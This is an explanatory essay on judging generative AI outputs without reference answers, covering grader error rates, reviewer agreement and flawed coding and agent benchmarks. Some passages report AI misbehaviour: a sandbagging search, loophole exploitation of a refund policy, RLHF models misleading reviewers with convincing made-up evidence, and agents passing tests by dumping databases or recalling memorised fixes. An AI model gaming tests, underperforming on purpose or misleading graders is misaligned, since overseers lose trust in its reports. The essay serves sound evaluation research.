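# The test oracle problem for open-ended generative outputs: judging failures without reference answers

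## What a test oracle is, and why generated text, code and actions lack one

A test oracle is any procedure that decides whether an output is acceptable. It may rely on a stored answer, a rule, a second program, a person who reads the output, or another model. Every test needs one, because after picking an input, running the system and observing the output, the tester must still determine whether the output passes or fails.

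The oracle problem is the difficulty of judging whether a system's output is correct, reliably and with a practical amount of effort. Software engineers have faced it for half a century. It has become more pressing with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because most of what they produce has no reference answer. There is no single correct essay, for example, or single correct sequence of clicks for rebooking a trip. Anyone who wants to know how often such a system fails has to rely on people, programs or other models to judge its outputs, and all of these make mistakes.

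*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called some programs "non-testable" because people write them to find an answer they don't have, so they have nothing to check the output against. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, credits Weyuker with overturning the textbook view that every test comes with its expected result. Testers mostly have a partial oracle, which lets them reject some wrong answers without knowing the right one. For example, a tester who doesn't know what 1.465732 × 2.74312 equals can still reject 7,000,000.

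Kaner goes further and says it is a myth that an oracle simply tells you whether a program passed. A real oracle helps you decide, but it can lead you to believe that the program passed when it did something wrong (a miss) or that it failed when it behaved properly (a false alarm). Kaner borrows an example from the tester Doug Hoffman, in which a program adds 2 and 2 and returns the expected 4 but takes ten hours, so something is badly broken. Hoffman's point was that nobody can write down everything that should be true when a test ends, so every oracle leaves something unchecked.

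Barr and colleagues also define a "ground truth" oracle, which always gives the right answer, but concede that nobody can know it outside trivial cases. In practice, people instead check an oracle against reference labels, which usually come from careful human review.

### Kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where their information comes from. A specified oracle uses a formal description of what the program should do. A derived oracle uses some other artefact: an earlier version of the program, a second version written independently by another team, or a relation that must hold between two runs (metamorphic testing). An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the particular program, because a crash or a buffer overflow is nearly always a fault. Where none of these is available, a person has to judge the output, and researchers look for ways to reduce that person's work. The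 survey covers 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, of which 317 dealt with specified oracles, 245 with derived ones and 76 with implicit ones. Only 56 dealt with what to do when no automatic oracle exists, which is the usual situation with generated text.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles for ordinary software. Most of the studies fit some version of Barr's scheme, but Mughal and Bilal had to add a category, "model-parametric", for verdicts that rest only on what the model absorbed in training. Just over half of the studies reach a verdict without any specification. Mughal and Bilal also point out that "LLM as a judge" describes how someone obtained a verdict and gives no reason to believe it. A model judge, meaning a language model that labels outputs as acceptable or not, may be applying a written policy,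 a rubric that a person supplied, or an unstated standard of its own, and the label doesn't show which.

### Free text, code and an agent's action

*Software Testing of Generative AI Systems* (Aleti, 2023) is an early description of what changes with generative models: the outputs are diverse, often no single answer is correct, and human evaluators may disagree about quality. These difficulties take different forms for text, code and actions.

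Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests) gives an example of the problem in free text. In one scenario, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection and then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. A nurse at a needle exchange might call that a good answer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively, and it flagged many such replies for their procedural detail, even ones that actively discouraged drug use. No stored answer could have settled the matter, because many different replies would have been fine and somebody has to interpret the criterion that a reply must not facilitate the requested harm. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes the general difficulty. Without an easy-to-apply oracle, the only way to know whether an output is right is to redo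 the system's work, by hand or through some other laborious judgement of meaning.

A computer can run generated code, but the tester still needs to know what the output should have been. Mughal and Bilal use the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Suppose a model writes a version that checks only whether the year divides by 4, so it wrongly returns "true" for 1900. If a second model writes tests from this code, it may well record "true" as the expected result, and the faulty function will pass. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) discusses earlier work which found that oracles written by language models tend to capture what the code does rather than what its author intended.

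Hiding the code from a model does not make its expected outputs reliable. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compared the expected outputs proposed by two small models with the outputs of accepted solutions, using only inputs on which all the accepted solutions agreed. The models were right on 44% and 59% of inputs in the development tasks, and on 28% and 50% in a separate set. Larger models would probably do better, but these were programming problems with known solutions, which are much more clearly defined than a client's paragraph about what an invoicing system should do. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) had models derive oracles from such prose requirements and found that accuracy varied substantially across bugs and models.

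Tests of agents, models that act through tools, often go wrong because of something their designers did not foresee. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic on a benchmark in which customers asked for modifications that the written policy did not allow. The model found an indirect way to give the customer what they wanted, but the benchmark scored this as a failure because the people who wrote the rubric had expected a refusal. Anthropic calls the behaviour "loophole exploitation" in its model card and "creative problem solving" in its blog post. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out any path to a modification, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about the policy's wording.

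Whether the output is text, code or actions, the same prompt can also produce different outputs on different runs, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. One acceptable output is therefore weak evidence that the next will be acceptable. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, propose "aggregated" oracles, which judge a batch of runs together under a rule that suits the requirement. A single violation fails the batch if the output must follow a fixed data format, but a majority of polite replies may be enough if the requirement is politeness.

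### Three separate questions

Reports on generative models often conflate three questions: what counts as a failure, whether a given output is one, and how often failures occur. Separating them helps because their answers can be wrong for different reasons.

Deciding what counts as a failure means choosing what the system is for and which harms matter. Dobslaw and colleagues describe this as refining a goal, such as safety, into checkable properties, such as "does not generate offensive language". If two people disagree about the injection advice, neither has misread the reply, and collecting more replies won't settle the disagreement.

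Deciding whether an output is a failure is a classification task, and the grader (the person, program or model that applies the label) can be wrong. Even a mechanical check may test something slightly different from what was intended. In ExploitGym, a benchmark that Anthropic reports on, an agent has to break into a program through a particular known vulnerability and read a secret string, the "flag". Software can confirm that the agent has the flag, but agents sometimes get in through a different flaw, so a model judge also checks which vulnerability the agent used. In Anthropic's results, the judge was the same model as the one being tested.

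The frequency of failures depends on the inputs and the configuration, so both must be specified. Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of Anthropic's single-turn harmful requests without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and to 99.53% with the consumer site's system prompt. The failure rate, θ, is the true share of failures among outputs from a stated distribution of inputs. A test directly measures the flagged rate, p, which is the share of outputs that the grader labels as failures.

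### Reading a grader's errors off a table

The gap between θ and p can be very large when failures are rare. Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs, 100 of them failures, and a grader labels every output as follows.

| | Failure | Not a failure | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader flags it | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Grader passes it | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Medicine supplies the vocabulary, with a failure in the place of the disease. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, define the measures from a table of this shape:

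- Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true failures that the grader flags: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- Specificity (Sp) is the share of non-failures that the grader passes: 97,902 / 99,900 = 98%.
- Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures: 90 / 2,088 = 4.3%.

Only about one in 23 flagged outputs is a real failure. The grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags only 2% of acceptable outputs, but there are 999 acceptable outputs for every failure, so most of the outputs it flags are acceptable. The same thing happens with good medical tests. In *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025) consider an HIV test with 99.7% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity. In a population where 0.24% of people carry the virus, only about 14% of positive results are correct.

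Sensitivity and specificity are each computed within one column of the table, so they do not change merely because failures become rarer or more common, whereas precision does. (They can still shift if the failures themselves become harder to recognise.) Youden's J combines the two:

J = Se + Sp − 1 = 0.90 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.88

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that labels at random has a J of 0. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that J is the right measure for choosing a judge to compare models, because the difference between two models' flagged rates equals J times the difference between their true failure rates. The paper warns against using plain accuracy, and the table shows why. This grader labels 97,992 of the 100,000 outputs correctly, or 98.0%, while a grader that passed everything would be 99.9% accurate with a J of 0.

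When failures are this rare, though, J can also hide large differences in how many flagged outputs people have to read. If the two error rates were swapped, so that sensitivity was 98% and specificity 90%, J would still be 0.88. The grader would catch eight more failures, but it would flag 10,088 outputs, and precision would fall below 1%.

Papers differ on which class they call positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses "positive" for a correct answer, so its "sensitivity" is the specificity in the table above, and its "specificity" is the table's sensitivity. Switching conventions changes precision but not J.

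### Why "fewer than one failure in a thousand" depends on the grader

A confidence interval is a range that an analyst computes from a sample to show how far chance in the sampling could have moved the estimate. The method for a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For the table, the 95% interval for the flagged rate is narrow, from about 2.00% to 2.18%, but far from the true failure rate of 0.1%. The arithmetic is correct, but the interval accounts only for chance in which outputs were sampled and assumes that every label is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that authors state what randomness their intervals represent, such as the choice of test items, repeated runs of the judge, or the estimation of the judge's own error rates.

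Numbers like these can end up in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author starts from a broad claim, breaks it into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. One narrower claim might be that an assistant gives dangerous instructions in fewer than one in a thousand replies to a certain kind of request. The evidence would be a set of graded outputs, so any errors in the grading would carry over to the claim.

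With the grader in the table, a model that never failed would still get about 2,000 flags per 100,000 outputs, and a model with 200 failures, twice the limit, would get about 2,176. Telling the two apart requires a precise estimate of the grader's specificity, which determines the number of false flags. If the specificity were 97.9% instead of 98%, the model with no failures would get 2,100 flags, more than the table shows for a model with 100 failures.

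When a grader flags very few outputs, the main concern becomes missed failures. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign requests in one test and that Fable 5.1 refused none. A grader that produces so few flags cannot be raising many false alarms, but it could still be missing failures, and the flagged rate would not reveal this. In the running example, a grader with perfect specificity and 5% sensitivity would flag about 5 of the 100 failures, so the measured failure rate would be about one-twentieth of the true rate.

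Checking flagged outputs by hand does not reveal the failures that a grader missed. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of a search for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade each one. A researcher then followed up on every transcript with a nonzero sandbagging score or a score of at least 3 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. This step can remove Sonnet's false alarms, but it doesn't catch transcripts that Sonnet wrongly passed, so a low rate from such a search is only as reliable as Sonnet's sensitivity, which must be measured separately.

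## Human review: what it costs and how far reviewers agree

People usually produce the reference labels needed to measure a grader's sensitivity by reading a sample of outputs and applying a written policy. The work is slow, and careful reviewers often disagree.

### From a written policy to a reference label

Reviewers need a written policy to apply, and it is often too short. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) note that content-moderation systems typically define each category of harm in a sentence or two, so readers fill the gaps with their own ideas. Their own definition of harassment, written at Cisco, runs to more than 300 lines. It separates whether anyone in the conversation tried to cause harm from whether harmful material appeared, two questions that reviewers easily mix up. If a user asks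 for a defamatory message and the model refuses, the user tried to cause harm but no harmful material appeared.

Reviewers can also use a rating scale. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave reviewers five levels, from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", with a short description of each. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) labeled prompts on four levels, with "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" in the middle. Calculating a failure rate requires a yes-or-no judgment, so someone must set a threshold on the scale. Ferrao and colleagues counted "uncertain harmful" as harmful. The choice is less obvious on the five-point scale, where level 2, "mildly harmful", means a "minor, negligible impact".

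The project then has to find and train its reviewers. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional work in 44 occupations, OpenAI required its experts to have at least four years' experience and to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Ferrao and colleagues had six students all label the same 30 prompts as a pilot, and finalised the guidelines only after seeing which cases caused trouble.

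Reviewers should not know which model they are judging, though this is hard to guarantee. OpenAI removed model names from the files in GDPval, but Grok's work occasionally included the name Grok.

Finally, more than one person labels each output. Someone then settles any disputes, a step called adjudication, and that decision becomes the reference label. In *DisaBench*, a Microsoft test for harms to disabled people, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) assigned each of 525 model replies to two of four reviewers. When the two disagreed, a fifth person decided without knowing who had given which label.

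### What a label costs

The time per label depends mostly on what the reviewer has to read. Ferrao and colleagues report a median of 57 seconds for a prompt, including a one-sentence description of what the user wanted. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) allowed reviewers three minutes to check an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to check a program. They paid $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, they paid $1 to $9, depending on whether the verdict was correct and how confident the reviewer was.

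Reviewing professional work costs far more. Each comparison in GDPval took over an hour on average, and an expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues price that review at $86 using median wages for each occupation, which they say probably understates what such experienced people would charge.

Review time and expense grow quickly when failures are rare. In the running example, one output in 1,000 is a failure. A reviewer who spent 57 seconds on each output would read for about 16 hours, on average, for every failure in the sample. A second reviewer would double that. At $86 per review, a single reviewer would cost $86,000 per failure, so a team's choice of which outputs to send to reviewers matters a great deal.

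### Why 97% agreement can be poor

Two reviewers can agree most of the time simply because both of them pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. It compares the agreement they actually reached, Pₒ, with the agreement they would reach by chance, Pₑ, if each kept their overall rate of flagging but chose the outputs at random:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Suppose two reviewers label the same 1,000 outputs and each flags 20 of them.

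| | B flags it | B passes it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A flags it | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| A passes it | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers agree on 970 outputs, or 97%. By chance they would both flag 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of outputs and both pass 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04%, so Pₑ is 96.08%. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. The table shows that when one reviewer flags an output, the other flags it only a quarter of the time. If each reviewer had flagged half the outputs and they still agreed on 97%, kappa would have been 0.94.

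One set of reviews can thus have lower raw agreement than another but a higher kappa. Ferrao and colleagues had two people accept or reject 100 model-written descriptions of what a user wanted. The two reviewers agreed on 80% of them, and kappa was 0.597, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement.

Kappa depends on how common failures are, so the same two reviewers can get quite different values on samples with different failure rates. This makes comparing kappa between studies risky. Publishing the whole two-by-two table avoids the problem.

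### How much reviewers disagree in practice

Two reviewers judged each of the 525 replies in DisaBench and disagreed on 143. That is 73% agreement, but chance alone would produce about 61%, because about a quarter of the labels were "harmful". Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. All four reviewers had personal experience of disability and used the same rubric.

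Kim and colleagues report that adjudication raised the harm rate from 17.5% to 23.6%, but the two figures cover different sets of replies. The first is the share of harmful replies among the 382 on which both reviewers agreed, and the second covers all 525. The fifth reviewer judged 57 of the 143 disputed replies (40%) harmful, so dropping them would have excluded the group in which harm was more common.

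Berlin and Swanda measured disagreement among three people who labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. All three had the full, detailed policy. They failed to agree unanimously on whether a conversation showed an intent to commit non-violent crime in 118 of the 392 conversations, or 301 per 1,000. Three models from different companies, given the same policy, had a rate of 84 per 1,000. The gap was much smaller for harassment, with 43 per 1,000 for the people and 38 for the models.

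The models were more consistent, but this doesn't show that they were more accurate, since three models can make the same mistake. Cisco also sells AI security products, so it has some interest in the result. Still, agreement among the human reviewers was strikingly low for people who had hundreds of lines of guidance.

GDPval instead has experts compare a model's work with a human's. An expert's verdict scores 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference in their scores, so it is 0.5 when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Average agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and OpenAI's automated grader.

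The automated grader agrees with experts nearly as often as a second expert does, but coin tosses would agree with them 50% of the time. Chance agreement is higher when one side usually wins. GPT-4o's work beat the human's 12.5% of the time, and two graders who picked winners at random in that proportion would agree on 78% of comparisons, ignoring ties. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weaker models, which they attribute to those models' work being easier to tell from a professional's. Higher chance agreement probably explains part of it too.

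Narrower questions can produce much higher agreement. *MKA* (2026), another test of professional tasks, uses GDPval's agreement measure but has three experts pass or fail each item of a rubric. The experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. Much of the potential disagreement is probably now over what the rubric should contain, which the 99.8% figure doesn't measure. If nearly all the items passed, some of the agreement would also be due to chance.

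Reviewers who can give partial credit may disagree even when they use a rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), only 46.7% of pairs of expert scores fell within ten percentage points of each other. When one score came from an expert and the other from an automated grader, 40% of pairs did.

### Careless mistakes and missing expertise

Reviewers disagree for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Some do the task wrong. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They fitted readable rules to each person's labels and compared them with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although their task was to judge the model's reply.

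Berlin and Swanda found similar mistakes in the 91 cases where most of the people disagreed with most of the models. Some reviewers labeled a conversation "financial harm" and therefore did not mark it as non-violent crime, although both labels could apply. Others reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the policy's tests. Clearer instructions and spot checks should reduce these errors.

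Other reviewers follow the instructions but lack the knowledge to see the harm. One prompt in DisaBench comes from a user who feels unsafe leaving the house and asks for a list of everything that could go wrong. Someone who knows agoraphobia would recognise that a thorough list feeds the fear, but to other reviewers it looks helpful. Kim and colleagues say that their adjudicator, an expert in attacking AI systems who had no experience of disability, flagged fewer subtle harms than reviewers whose own experience matched the case, so the final rate of 23.6% may be too low. Adding more reviewers with the same gap in knowledge would not have helped.

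### Fluent wrong answers

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, particularly if the output is persuasive. Wen and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. They had people judge answers from two models, before and after RLHF. Each model had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

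In the paper, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that a reviewer accepts. When failure is the positive class, the same error is a false negative, so the reviewers' sensitivity is 1 minus the paper's false positive rate.

| Task | Sensitivity before RLHF | Sensitivity after RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions, reward built for this task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general-purpose reward | 53.3% | 29.8% |
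| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Wen and colleagues calculated these figures only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the drop. The share of answers that reviewers approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the share of correct answers barely changed. A developer who relied on these reviewers would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

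Reviewers took at least as much care with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a reviewer wrote. On the reading questions, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more convincing made-up evidence.

The size of the effect may differ for current models or for reviewers with more time. For programming, the training reward also only simulated a hurried reviewer, since a program earned it by passing the two simplest tests available. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often. I expect the risk to be greatest where a developer trains a model on the approval of reviewers similar to those who later grade it. A second reviewer offers little protection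 in that case, because the same fluent answer can fool both.

### When the instructions allow more than one answer

Some disagreements would remain even among attentive experts with plenty of time. In a study by Oesterling and colleagues, some raters marked a reply unsafe if the model changed the subject without refusing. The experts had called such replies safe, but the policy did not specify whether changing the subject was enough to make a reply safe.

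Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when an item can have more than one correct rating. The usual practice is to make each reviewer choose one option and take the majority's choice as the truth. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each reviewer for a response set, which contains every option the reviewer considers reasonable.

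The difference is easiest to see with a yes-or-no question. Let *a* be the share of reviewers who think that only "failure" is reasonable, *b* the share who think both answers are, and *f* the probability that someone in the second group picks "failure" when forced to choose. Leaving careless errors aside:

- share who choose "failure" when forced = *a* + *f* × *b*
- share who consider "failure" reasonable = *a* + *b*

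Suppose 30% of reviewers see a clear failure, 30% could accept either label and 40% see no failure. If the undecided reviewers all choose "not a failure", only 30% vote "failure" and the output passes, even though 60% would have accepted "failure". The forced vote would be the same if 30% saw a clear failure and nobody was undecided, so it is impossible to tell from the vote alone how many reviewers would have accepted "failure".

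The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell reviewers to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend collecting more than one rating per item and keeping the spread of ratings. In their simulations, one rating per item with the extra option was as useful for choosing a model judge as three ratings without it. Whoever runs the test must then set a cut-off, which Guerdan and colleagues describe as a policy decision. For example, an output could count as toxic if at least half of reviewers would accept that label.

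Guerdan and colleagues also tried the approach on real comments that people had rated for toxicity, using five commercial models as judges. The usual way of choosing a judge picked one that performed up to 34% worse than the judge their method picked. The original raters had given only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how many would also have accepted "toxic". The result shows that the choice of method can matter, but the 34% depends partly on that assumption.

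### The case for a single label

Even when reviewers disagree, it makes sense to settle on one label, because a filter has to block a reply or let it through, and a claim about a failure rate needs one stated definition of failure. Berlin and Swanda argue that a disagreement often reveals a missing rule, which the policy's owner can then write. When they replaced paragraph-length definitions with full policies, disagreement between models on real ChatGPT conversations fell by a factor of up to 57.

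Their method leaves some hard cases. The leading models still disagreed 191 times, and most of the cases in a checked sample were ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the same policy. Writing a ruling for such a case settles the label by choosing one reading of the policy. Oesterling and colleagues warn that majority votes can likewise erase the views of smaller groups.

For most safety tests, I think the headline figure should be based on a single adjudicated label, provided that the team keeps the individual labels and shows how much the figure depends on them. In DisaBench, for example, the harm rate is 12.8% if a reply counts as harmful only when both reviewers say so, and 40.0% if one reviewer is enough. The adjudicated rate is 23.6%, and a reader who knows all three figures can see how much the fifth reviewer's judgement mattered.

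### A new threshold means a new failure rate

Berlin and Swanda had one model label the same HarmBench conversations under several definitions of non-violent crime. The resulting sets of labels differed from each other on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations. For hate speech, which has tighter boundaries, the range was 3 to 20.

For GDPval, OpenAI asked additional experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and catastrophic about 3% of the time. Most often, they judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. "Failure" could reasonably mean losing the comparison, being unfit for use or being dangerous, and the failure rate would differ greatly depending on the definition.

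Changing the threshold also changes the grader's measured accuracy, even if the grader's labels stay the same. In the running example, the grader catches 90 of the 100 failures. Suppose the team decides that 100 milder cases are also failures, and the grader had already flagged 30 of them. The true failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The grader then catches 120 of 200 failures, so its sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, while its specificity stays at about 98%. The team would have to relabel its calibration set (the outputs with both a grader label and a reference label) before reporting sensitivity under the new policy.

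## Grading by rules, tests and checks of the final state

Some graders need no judgement at run time because a person has already specified what counts as a failure, using a list of phrases, a set of tests or a copy of the database as it should look at the end. A computer can then label 100,000 outputs without anyone reading them, and the same output normally gets the same label every time.

### Matching phrases

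The simplest grader for a safety test searches each reply for phrases from a list of stock refusals, such as "I can't help with that". If it finds one, it counts the reply as a refusal and passes it. Otherwise it flags the reply as a failure.

A grader that checks for a list of refusal phrases misses the failure when a model apologises and then gives the harmful instructions anyway. The injection advice in Anthropic's system card could easily have passed such a check, because the model declined to name a dose before giving procedural detail. The grader also raises a false alarm when a model refuses by suggesting a crisis line and uses none of the listed phrases.

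Agents are also hard to grade because they may stop without saying why. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hacking agents stay within stated limits. Many runs that failed to complete a forbidden task contained no refusal, so the researchers graded the agents' actions instead of looking for refusals.

Phrase matching can also check for a correct answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for agent benchmarks and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. It advises benchmark authors to allow for equivalent wordings and for negation, since "not refundable" contains "refundable", and to prevent an agent from passing by listing every possible answer. In τ-bench, where agents act as customer-service staff, an agent could pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks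 by printing the entire database, because it contained the expected text.

### Running tests on generated code

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The grader runs a set of these tests on the generated code and passes the code only if every test succeeds. It misses any wrong behaviour that no test exercises.

The best-known example is SWE-bench, which draws its tasks from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch, or change to the code, without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass and are run again to check that the patch hasn't broken something else. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks chosen from 1,699 that software engineers had reviewed.

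Even these vetted tests accept a good deal of wrong code. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write extra tests, then ran the agents' patches and the developers' own fix on them. Two people with testing experience reviewed any differences in the results. This process revealed 26 tasks with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tests were wrong. One task asked for a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data. The original test removed values from x and y together, so it accepted a patch that crashed when only x had missing values.

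The software that read the test logs was also faulty. In one case, it treated the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Fixing the software brought the number of wrongly accepted patches to 169.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used models to write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then to write new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

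The new tests rejected 19.78% of the accepted patches, but this is not the share of wrong patches that the original tests missed. Thirty agents attempting 500 tasks make 15,000 attempts, so 3,959 had already failed the original tests. If all of these verdicts are right, 6,143 attempts were wrong and the original tests had a sensitivity of 64%, meaning they caught 64% of the wrong attempts.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the new tests, which a model wrote. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn that additional tests can expose missed faults but also reject valid alternatives. They cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed textually from the developers' versions. SWE-ABS includes a step that loosens tests tied to one particular fix, but this step also relies on a model.

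### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 Verified tasks, choosing those that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct patch that uses another name fails before any test can run.

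The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model kept failing them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were impossible, no model could score above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning showed that it remembered a required parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Tests that are too narrow therefore favour a model that has seen the official fix over one that solves the problem independently. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, although the research organisation Epoch AI was still maintaining its own runs in March, according to the change log in its *SWE-bench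 Verified*.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation on 8 July (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Software agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each task, and 249 were judged broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

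The best model had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which is more than the share of sound tasks, so it must have passed some broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, a problem the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark.

Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, measured both kinds of error. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that it ran each of ten model configurations three times on 30 tasks from each benchmark, then had a model judge decide whether the patches worked.

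| Benchmark | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

If these are shares of the wrong and correct patches respectively, SWE-Bench Pro's tests have a sensitivity of 91.5% and a specificity of 76%. A model whose patches were all correct would then score only 76%. The comparison calls for caution because Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark and a model supplied the reference labels. DeepSWE still has a plausible advantage. Its 113 tasks were written from scratch, and Epoch AI notes that its hand-written checks look at observable behaviour rather than a specific implementation. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, has replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE.

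Test suites, like other graders, need a calibration set. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides one by collecting correct and incorrect patches for each task. A tester can then count the incorrect patches a suite accepts and the correct ones it rejects.

### Comparing the final state with the intended one

An agent's work often changes a database, a file system or a website. A state check compares the final state with a target state that an annotator prepared, and passes the agent if the two match. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change a database, for example by rebooking a flight. Some tasks also require particular text in the agent's replies.

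A check of the database reveals little about how the agent reached the final state, so an agent could mislead a customer and still pass. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which introduces the latest version of the benchmark, says that success on its new banking tasks depends on the database updates, not on how convincing the conversation sounds.

An agent can also pass some tasks by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues point out that 38% of the original airline tasks are impossible by design, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. An idle agent could pass 6% of the retail tasks.

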